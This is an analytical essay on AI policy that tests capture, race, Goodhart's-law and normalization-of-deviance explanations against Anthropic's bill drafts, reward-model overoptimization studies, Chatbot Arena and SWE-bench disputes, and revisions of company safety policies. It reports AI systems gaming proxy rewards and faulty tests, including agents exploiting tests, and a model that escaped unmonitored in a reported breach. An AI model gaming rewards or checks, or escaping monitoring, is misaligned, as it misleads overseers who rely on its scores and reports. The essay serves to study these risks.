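The October terms look much like capture. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but not the harm of leaving it on the market. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that payment to evaluators could not depend on their results. This safeguard rules out the most blatant kind of influence, but a company could still choose a lenient evaluator the next time.

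By November the enforcement terms fit race theory better than capture theory. The government could block internal training as well as public releases, and Amodei defended compulsory rules by arguing that one defecting company would be enough to endanger the public. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking favorable rules would have wanted that protection.

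Anyone who scored only the October text would have chosen capture theory, while anyone who scored only the November text would have leaned toward race theory. Anthropic's competitive position probably changed little in the six weeks between them. But safety advocates attacked the October draft, and the company promised to revise the part on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Democrats, who are more inclined to regulate AI, then won control of Congress. A company that adapts its proposals to whoever can pass them would have behaved in much the same way, so neither theory is needed to explain the difference between the texts.

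The draft bill is also better evidence than the November plan of what Anthropic would accept, because the bill's wording was precise enough to become law. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and a bill based on it could still contain self-certified evaluators or a high threshold for blocking a model.

### Who would pay

The principles in the November plan differ in how their costs fall on companies. The first three require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit evaluators. Much of that cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a startup with revenue of $100 million spends 10 percent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02 percent. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to those of a rival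 starting from nothing.

Small companies would escape these costs if the law applied only to frontier models. In a January essay discussed by Lawfare, Amodei said he wanted to spare smaller companies. The October draft applied to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. A threshold that rose as the largest models grew would address his objection. Whether a future bill includes one is a fairly clear test of the regulatory capture explanation.

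The fourth principle has the opposite effect. It would stop a company from using a significantly more capable new model in its own AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days. This wait would hurt the company with the best new model most, and wouldn't hurt a startup with no frontier model. If the proposer expected to stay in the lead, it would be asking for a rule that hurt itself, as race theory predicts.

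The sacrifice may be small, however. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in one model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. These figures describe the pace of the whole field, so they do not show what one company would lose in sales.

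Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version, which is 16 to 23 percent of what Amodei wants the law to require. One would expect this gap if the company wants a strict limit but will not accept it alone. A critic could reply that Anthropic chose 14 days because it placed little burden on the company.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise is only weak evidence for capture, because the two-team model also says that both teams gain from an enforced limit. The share prices of other companies would be more useful. If the plan ends a harmful race, Anthropic's closest rivals should gain too, but if it protects Anthropic, smaller competitors should lose. A single morning of trading is poor evidence in any case, especially for a stock that had dipped below its initial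 offering price the week before.

Along with the plan, Amodei wants export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation produces cheap substitutes for Anthropic's products, and Stigler's list included restrictions on substitutes. Amodei justifies the measures by the danger of authoritarian governments and of misuse, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download. The security argument may be correct even if Anthropic profits from the measures. To separate the motives, one could look for a restriction that would improve security but hurt Anthropic's sales, and see whether the company supports it.

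The fifth principle, a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry, is the hardest to score. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, those behind could not catch up, and the leader would keep its position for as long as the law lasted. If the limit applied only to models beyond the current best, the others could catch up. Amodei's outline is compatible with both versions, and he wrote it while running a company that had recently been in the lead. His position would be better evidence if Anthropic were a year behind and he still asked for the same limit.

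## Goodhart's law: from public statistics to AI training

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Applying the law requires only a number, what it is supposed to track, and some idea of how hard people are trying to raise it, whereas race and capture theories depend on judging why a company acted as it did. All three requirements are unusually easy to identify in AI training, so researchers have been able to test the law by experiment.

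### Money targets and test scores

Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it "for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in the same decade. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator, the more people will distort both the indicator and the activity it was meant to monitor. For example, he thought school tests were useful under ordinary teaching but misleading once scores became the goal of teaching.

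British monetary policy soon provided another case. For much of the 1970s the Bank of England penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging some loans in forms that the money statistics did not count. When the penalties ended in June 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books, and the main measure of the money supply grew by about 5 percent in July alone. The government had just set a growth target of 7 to 11 percent for the whole year, but actual growth was about 19 percent. Inflation still fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983, though it should have stayed high if the old link between money and prices had held.

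Goodhart based his law on an earlier breakdown in the same statistics, so the events after 1980 are better evidence for it than the ones he started from. They are not conclusive, because the government also lifted controls on moving money abroad in 1979, and interest rates were very high. Either could have weakened the link even if nobody had set a target.

### The reward as the measure

In one common kind of training, a program gives each of a language model's answers a score, called the reward, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states formally how Goodhart's law applies to this process. For a prompt x and an answer y, r*(x, y) is how good the answer is by the designers' own standards, and the proxy reward r̃(x, y) is the score used in training. No program can observe r* directly. Training can go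 wrong whenever r̃ ranks answers differently from r*. In Goodhart's terms, r̃ is the measure, r* is what it should track, and training puts pressure on the measure.

Applying Goodhart's law to AI training leaves less room for interpretation than applying "complexity" or "deviance". Whether AI is tightly coupled depends on how a writer defines coupling, and whether OpenAI's staff normalized a warning depends on what they were thinking. But the reward is a number computed by a program that exists before training begins, so researchers who disagree about Goodhart's law can still agree on what the reward was. Anyone can likewise inspect the faulty tests that Vaid's cheating agents exploited. The designers' intention is harder to determine, so most experiments use a second score in its place.

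An invented example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful proxy can go wrong. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, and C is rare, so it looks sound on a typical sample. Suppose the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. C is chosen whenever it appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^n. Average true quality rises from 0.74 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 4, because A is chosen over B more often. It then falls to 0.81 at n = 10 and 0.47 at n = 100, while the average reward keeps rising.

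### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in real language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's judgments, optimized a language model against each proxy, and then scored the results with the gold model.

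Their formulas relate the gold score to how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model favors answers it would once have rarely given. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves are

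Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the original model. The constant α represents the early gains from optimization, and β determines how quickly they are lost. Both are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

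| n | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score reaches about 1.36 at d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. With both methods, β was smaller for larger proxies, which made them safer to optimize against.

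Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000. This was a real test because, in the example above, most of the decline comes after n = 1,000, so a formula that merely fitted the earlier data could easily have missed it. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping one that worked well, and they note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

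### What later experiments changed

Some methods train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Distance from the original model is, by itself, a poor predictor of when the decline will start in a new setup. Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare methods, since reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same gain. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters deteriorated severely at distances where a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, consistently caused that model to decline quickly.

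Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. When data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, because K should grow only as fast as log M. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, however, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

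Those tests selected or reweighted existing answers without retraining a model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using smaller AI judges as the proxy and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. One model's gold rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 then reached by a model trained with an off-the-shelf judge.

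Their other results complicate the idea that a better measure makes a safer target. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but training with judges that answered immediately produced better-rated writers in seven of eight comparisons. Larger writers also peaked earlier with the reasoning judge, at about step 130 for the largest and step 320 for the next largest. Gao and colleagues found that size had almost no effect, but they measured distance rather than training steps, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

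A gold model makes the experiment possible, but it is another proxy for what readers want, and its ratings are open to question. In one of the highly rated sets of stories that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94 percent began with the same line. When they used a different AI judge to compare the two groups of writers, it chose those trained by the quick judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

### When harder optimization does no harm

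A proxy can be wrong and still be safe to optimize. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is also the best. The article also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies four possible patterns as optimization increases: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

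Random error in the proxy is also less dangerous than it sounds. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score. If quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the score. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the declines in quality they observed. They attribute those mostly to systematic errors on unusual answers, such as when a proxy that has learned to favor length keeps doing so after answers are already too long.

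Checking exactly whether a task was completed removes most of the problem. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes tuning the software around AI agents with a reward based on verified task completion in a simulated environment, so the gains did not come from agents fooling a scorer. At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model optimized for a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout.

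Sometimes more pressure helps throughout the range that researchers test. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on how far a model could drift from its starting point, its peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The rating might still have fallen under more pressure, as Goodhart's law predicts, but a run that stops before the peak looks the same as one that has no peak. This prediction can't be tested unless defenders of the law say how much more pressure to apply.

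### How much credit the old law deserves

Goodhart and Campbell correctly predicted the direction of the effect decades before anyone trained a language model. But Goodhart's law does not include the coefficients α and β or specify how much optimization is too much. The curves came from experiments. Gao and colleagues also note that researchers had often observed the effect before 2022, so their study measured a known problem rather than confirming a surprising prediction. A researcher who had never heard of Goodhart could have expected much the same result from the theory of overfitting.

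The popular version of Goodhart's law is wrong when optimization pressure is low, since all the gains in the best-of-n table up to n = 147 come from using the measure as a target. The obvious baseline, that a higher reward will keep bringing better answers, is more accurate than the law before the peak and less accurate after it. Someone who knows only the law can't tell which side of the peak a model is on.

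Goodhart's law does better against the rival explanation of random noise. Normally distributed noise would produce disappointing gains but no decline. Several experiments found a decline, which the law had led people to expect.

### Chatbot Arena as a target

Public leaderboards allow a test of the law on AI companies. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes one such leaderboard, the website Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate ratings like those in chess. The rating is the measure, and companies feel pressure to raise it because they want to rank highly. It is less clear what the rating should track, since "a good model" could mean one that people enjoy, one that is accurate, or one that does useful work.

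In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The standard version, which the public could download, ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because many models' scores differ only slightly.

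In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's reply that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and adds that the site did not specifically forbid customized ones. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as admitting of the model's published benchmarks that "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

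*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem went well beyond one model. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. This is also best-of-n sampling, but the company chooses among models instead of answers. To show the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

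Arena's *Our response* disputes much of this. It says that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that the two scores have overlapping margins of error. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It dismisses a claimed boost of more than 100 points because the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The article gives the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

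On a chess-style scale, 11 points would raise a model's expected share of wins against an equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 percent, and 100 points would raise it to 64 percent. The actual gain probably depends on how many votes each variant receives. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. Overlapping margins therefore don't show that selection is harmless, because picking the highest score favors models that scored well by chance. But Arena is right that fresh votes would remove this kind of error.

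New votes would not remove the effect of tuning a model to the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training data from the site. As that share grew, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. The gains did not carry over to MMLU, though the drop there was too small and uneven to show that the training did harm.

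Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's. By Goodhart's reasoning, though, that correlation might not hold once someone trains a model on similar prompts. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, as Arena was defending its own ratings and several of its critics worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still maintains that selective disclosure biases the scores.

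### A benchmark with faulty tests

A benchmark can fail because its tests are faulty, which is not a case of Goodhart's law. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 percent of the problems, a subset that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code without knowing what the tests expected might struggle to score much above 84 percent.

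The faulty tests would have misled people even if no company had cared about its score. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fixes, which were in public code that many companies use for training. This is closer to Campbell's worry about teaching to the test, though companies may have trained on that code for reasons other than raising their scores. Goodhart's law explains at most part of the benchmark's decline.

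### A prediction that could separate the explanations

In its response, Arena announced a rule that could help researchers determine what a high rating means. If a company tests more than 10 variants at once, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Researchers could record the score before and after those votes and compare both scores with results on tasks the site's voters never see.

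| Why the model ranked highly | Score after fresh votes | Results on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The company picked a lucky score | Falls, and falls more when there were more variants | No better than the other variants |
| The company tuned the model to voters' tastes | Stays high | No better, or worse |
| The model is better | Stays high | Better |

Only the middle row would be good evidence for Goodhart's law in its strong form. The researchers would have to choose the unseen tasks before the release, because almost any model does badly on some test, and a company's critics could look for that test afterwards.

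## A test fixed in advance: how AI companies revise their safety policies

AI companies' safety policies could be used to test the theory of normalization of deviance, much as leaderboards could be used to test Goodhart's law. The companies publish dated versions of these policies and usually explain the changes, so outsiders can see whether the rules get weaker and what happened shortly before. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this record to test whether the companies are drifting toward failure or learning from experience. The paper leaves the coding rules, deadlines and scoring to future researchers, and without these the same record can be read as evidence of either.

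### Four mechanisms and their counterparts in AI

Barkett and colleagues start from Vaughan's study of *Challenger* and add two more disasters, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They describe four mechanisms and match each to something in AI development.

| Mechanism | How it leads to failure | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is unsafe | Competition between leading companies, and between the United States and China |
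| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety | Good test results and releases without a catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy | The division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Safety teams whose findings do not reach or change release decisions |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to work with an industry instead of checking it | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

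The Boeing case illustrates the fourth mechanism. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nominally oversaw, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often the mechanisms end in failure. The mapping is also so loose that a reader would find a match for all four mechanisms at almost any large AI company, whether or not it was heading for trouble. "Erosion" fits especially awkwardly because it implies that oversight used to be stronger, yet Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic".

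They also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a sign that their concern about false assurance is no longer hypothetical. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. That may be false assurance, but people can also underestimate a new model without having become complacent.

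### Why learning looks similar

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their argument is the lack of "a smoking gun", because the full evidence for normalization appears only after a disaster. They concede that safety researchers' resignations and repeated revisions of safety policies also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to tell whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are normalizing deviance. They also predict the direction of the changes. Normalization should make the rules more permissive and entrench clauses that depend on competitors, while learning should leave thresholds "qualified or strengthened".

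The word "qualified" is a problem because a qualified threshold may be a weaker one. A company can learn that a rule was needlessly strict, in which case learning predicts a looser policy. Anthropic's October 2024 revision shows how hard such a case is to judge. On its policy updates page, the company reports that it had completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The revised policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that a short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In one domain, the company had also not designed its tests to establish a safety margin mentioned in the old policy, and the new policy replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

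Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. The company had missed a rule, no harm had resulted, and it then relaxed the rule, roughly the sequence Vaughan found at NASA. But Anthropic's reason is plausible, and six months may well produce better tests than three. We can't tell from the policy's text whether the company relaxed the rule for that reason or because missing it had caused no harm.

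The proposed test also fails to separate normalization from race theory, because both predict looser rules after competitive events. A company that openly drops a rule because its rivals won't follow it fits race theory better than Vaughan's account. A test should therefore record the company's stated reason for loosening a rule. If normalization is at work, companies should often justify looser rules by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far.

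### A pre-registration for 2027

The plan below is an illustration with invented probabilities. Barkett and colleagues did not write it, and nobody has registered it. To make it a real test, researchers would have to publish it before January 1, 2027.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Documents | The main safety policies of twelve named companies |
| Cases | The first five revisions of 2027 that coders rate as looser or stricter |
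| Coding | Two coders compare the old and new text in ten fixed situations |
| Events | A third person keeps separate lists of competitive and safety events for each company |
| Time window | An event counts if it occurred in the 60 days before the revision |
| Baselines | For direction, a coin toss; for timing, the share of all days in 2027 that fall within 60 days after an event |
| Counts against normalization | At most one of the five is looser, or looser revisions follow competitive events no more often than the baseline |
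| Counts against learning | At least four of the five are looser, or revisions follow safety events no more often than the baseline |

The twelve companies are those listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as having published such a policy. The test uses all twelve because three alone might not produce five usable revisions in a year. A series of revisions by one company, each less than 60 days after the last, counts as one revision, dated from the first. Otherwise a company that publishes every small correction would dominate the result. If fewer than five usable revisions appear in 2027, there is no verdict.

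Companies can also move a rule to another document. OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. A separate OpenAI framework from May 2026 explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements. Under the plan, a rule that moves counts as dropped unless the new document is equally binding. Researchers should also save regular copies of each page, because companies don't announce every edit. For example, the monitoring site ConductAtlas (2026) detected a reorganization of OpenAI's safety page on August 19.

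#### Coding the text

The coders read both versions of the policy and decide which one demands more of the company in each of ten situations. Counting changed clauses would be misleading, because several new reporting duties could outnumber one abandoned promise to stop training. In one situation, a model has crossed a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready. In others, a rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards, a scheduled test is overdue, or an outside reviewer asks for an unredacted report. At least four of the ten should concern stopping or delaying a model.

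A revision is looser if the situations in which the new text requires less than the old outnumber those in which it requires more by at least two. It is stricter if the reverse is true, and mixed otherwise. Mixed revisions are reported but do not count toward the five.

An assistant removes names and dates, replaces company jargon with neutral terms, and shuffles the two versions so that the coders don't know which is newer. Some coders will recognize a policy anyway, so each coder should guess the company and the date, and the researchers should report how often the guesses are right.

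The test needs at least two coders. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six AI governance arrangements against published criteria, without a second rater. Rost concedes that another analyst could reasonably disagree about the borderline ratings, and calls adding independent raters the most important next step.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

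Suppose the coders practice on seven past revisions, which gives 70 judgments. If they agree on 56, or 80 percent, and chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, kappa is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The plan requires a kappa of at least 0.6 in the practice round. If the coders fall short, the researchers must rewrite the rules before the year begins.

#### Choosing events and windows

A loose definition of a competitive event would make the timing test useless. If such events occurred at random ten times a year, 81 percent of 60-day windows would contain at least one. At three a year, the share would be 39 percent. Under the plan, a rival's release therefore counts as a competitive event only if the new model overtakes the company's best model on an index chosen beforehand. A safety event is a public report that one of the company's models caused unauthorized harm or may have reached a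 danger threshold.

The same model can lead to both a safety event and a competitive event. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). This was a safety event for OpenAI. When Astra launched in September, OpenAI claimed to have passed Anthropic, its main rival (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). The launch was a candidate competitive event for Anthropic.

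The sixty-day window is a compromise. A company may take longer than that to rewrite a policy, so the window will miss some real causes, but a much longer window would nearly always contain an event.

### Scoring five revisions

Suppose that each revision has a 0.7 probability of being looser if companies are normalizing deviance, and 0.3 if they are learning. Four of the five revisions turn out to be looser and one stricter. The likelihood ratio is

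(0.7⁴ × 0.3)/(0.3⁴ × 0.7) = (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

A reader who began with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of normalization over learning would end with slightly better than even odds. The exponent is the number of looser revisions minus the number of stricter ones, so disagreement over how to code a few revisions can change the result a lot.

| Final codes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 looser | 69 |
| 4 looser, 1 stricter | 12.7 |
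| 3 looser, 1 stricter, 1 mixed | 5.4 |
| 3 looser, 2 stricter | 2.3 |
| 2 looser, 3 stricter | 0.43 |

If the coders reclassify one revision from looser to stricter, the ratio falls from 12.7 to 2.3, and reclassifying a second makes the evidence slightly favor learning. Even unbiased mistakes weaken the test. If coders get 15 percent of revisions wrong at random, the probabilities of a "looser" code become 0.64 and 0.36, and four "looser" codes out of five give a ratio of only 5.6.

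The strength of this evidence also depends on the rival theory. Four looser revisions out of five favor normalization over learning by a ratio of 12.7, largely because the learning theory was given an invented 0.3 probability that each revision would be looser. Someone who thinks that learning loosens rules about half the time would use 0.5 instead, the same as a coin toss, and the ratio would fall to 2.3.

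The calculation also assumes that companies revise their policies independently, but they copy one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which risks to track. Looser rules can spread too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that when Anthropic withdrew a commitment in February 2026, many outsiders asked why anyone else should make it if Anthropic couldn't.

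If three of the four looser revisions stem from one company's decision, they should count as one. That leaves two looser revisions and one stricter, which brings the ratio back to 2.3. The researchers should group revisions that adopt the same change within six months, and report the score with and without the grouping. Revisions that only carry out a new law or government standard also belong in one group.

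### A trial on past revisions

The published revision histories of three companies are useful for practicing the coding rules but can't be used to test the theory, because Barkett and colleagues could already read most of these revisions, and so could anyone who chooses the coding rules now. The codes below are also rough, since they come from one reading with company names and dates visible.

| Revision | Main changes | Trial code |
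|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 (2.0) | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer preset test rules; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Looser |
| Anthropic, March–May 2025 (2.1 and 2.2) | More thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance; a security standard that no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Anthropic, February–July 2026 (3.0 to 3.4) | No promise to stop regardless of competitors; new public risk reports and outside reviews | Looser |
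| OpenAI, April 2025 (2) | A clause on rivals' releases; persuasion dropped; new safeguards against misaligned models | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (2.0) | New measures against deceptive models | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (3.0) | Narrower definitions of critical capabilities; more detail on risk assessment | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 (3.1) | Earlier tracking of some risks; higher security against misuse | Stricter |

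With three looser revisions and two stricter ones, the ratio is 2.3. Coding the two unclear cases as looser would raise it to 12.7, and coding both as stricter would lower it to 0.43, so how those two cases are coded could decide the outcome.

OpenAI's revision shows why coders might disagree. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) stressed that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". This change may be smaller than it sounds, because the earlier limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text much better on misalignment inside the company, but so vague about safeguards that it "isn't much of a commitment".

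Anthropic made all three of the clearly looser revisions, and Google DeepMind made both of the clearly stricter ones. Anthropic's standards are not necessarily lower, though. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It therefore had more room to loosen its policy than a company that started with a weaker one. Anthropic also publishes a detailed list of its changes, which makes looser terms easier to find.

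#### Clauses that depend on competitors

Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to entrench clauses that let companies adjust their safety rules in response to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clear example. It allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

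Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next version replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that they are safe. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If it has no significant lead and some of these competitors lack strong safety measures, it makes no firm promise to delay, but says it would strongly consider it.

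Google DeepMind's framework seems to have no equivalent clause. The closest thing in ConductAtlas's summary is an acknowledgment that security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

The February revision fits both sides of Barkett and colleagues' comparison. Anthropic (2026) presented it as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. But Semafor reported that an executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, it is meant to address a situation that has not yet arisen, in which one company pauses while careless rivals continue. A test based on competitive events would probably miss a change that a company makes because it expects competition later.

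In its May 2025 revision, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company said these insiders did not significantly affect the risk, which may be true. Even so, the event list should include a company's own launches as well as its rivals', because a launch is the most direct kind of production pressure.

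#### When practice changes and the policy doesn't

A study of revisions will also miss changes in practice that aren't written into the policy. NASA repeatedly waived its launch constraint, for example, and comparing versions of its written rules would not have shown this.

Practice can also become stricter without a revision of the framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. These steps gave up training time and computing power to address the failure directly, so they are good evidence of learning.

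In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. On September 1, 2026, *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The plan should therefore include a separate result for promised updates that do not appear on time.

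### Is independent oversight eroding?

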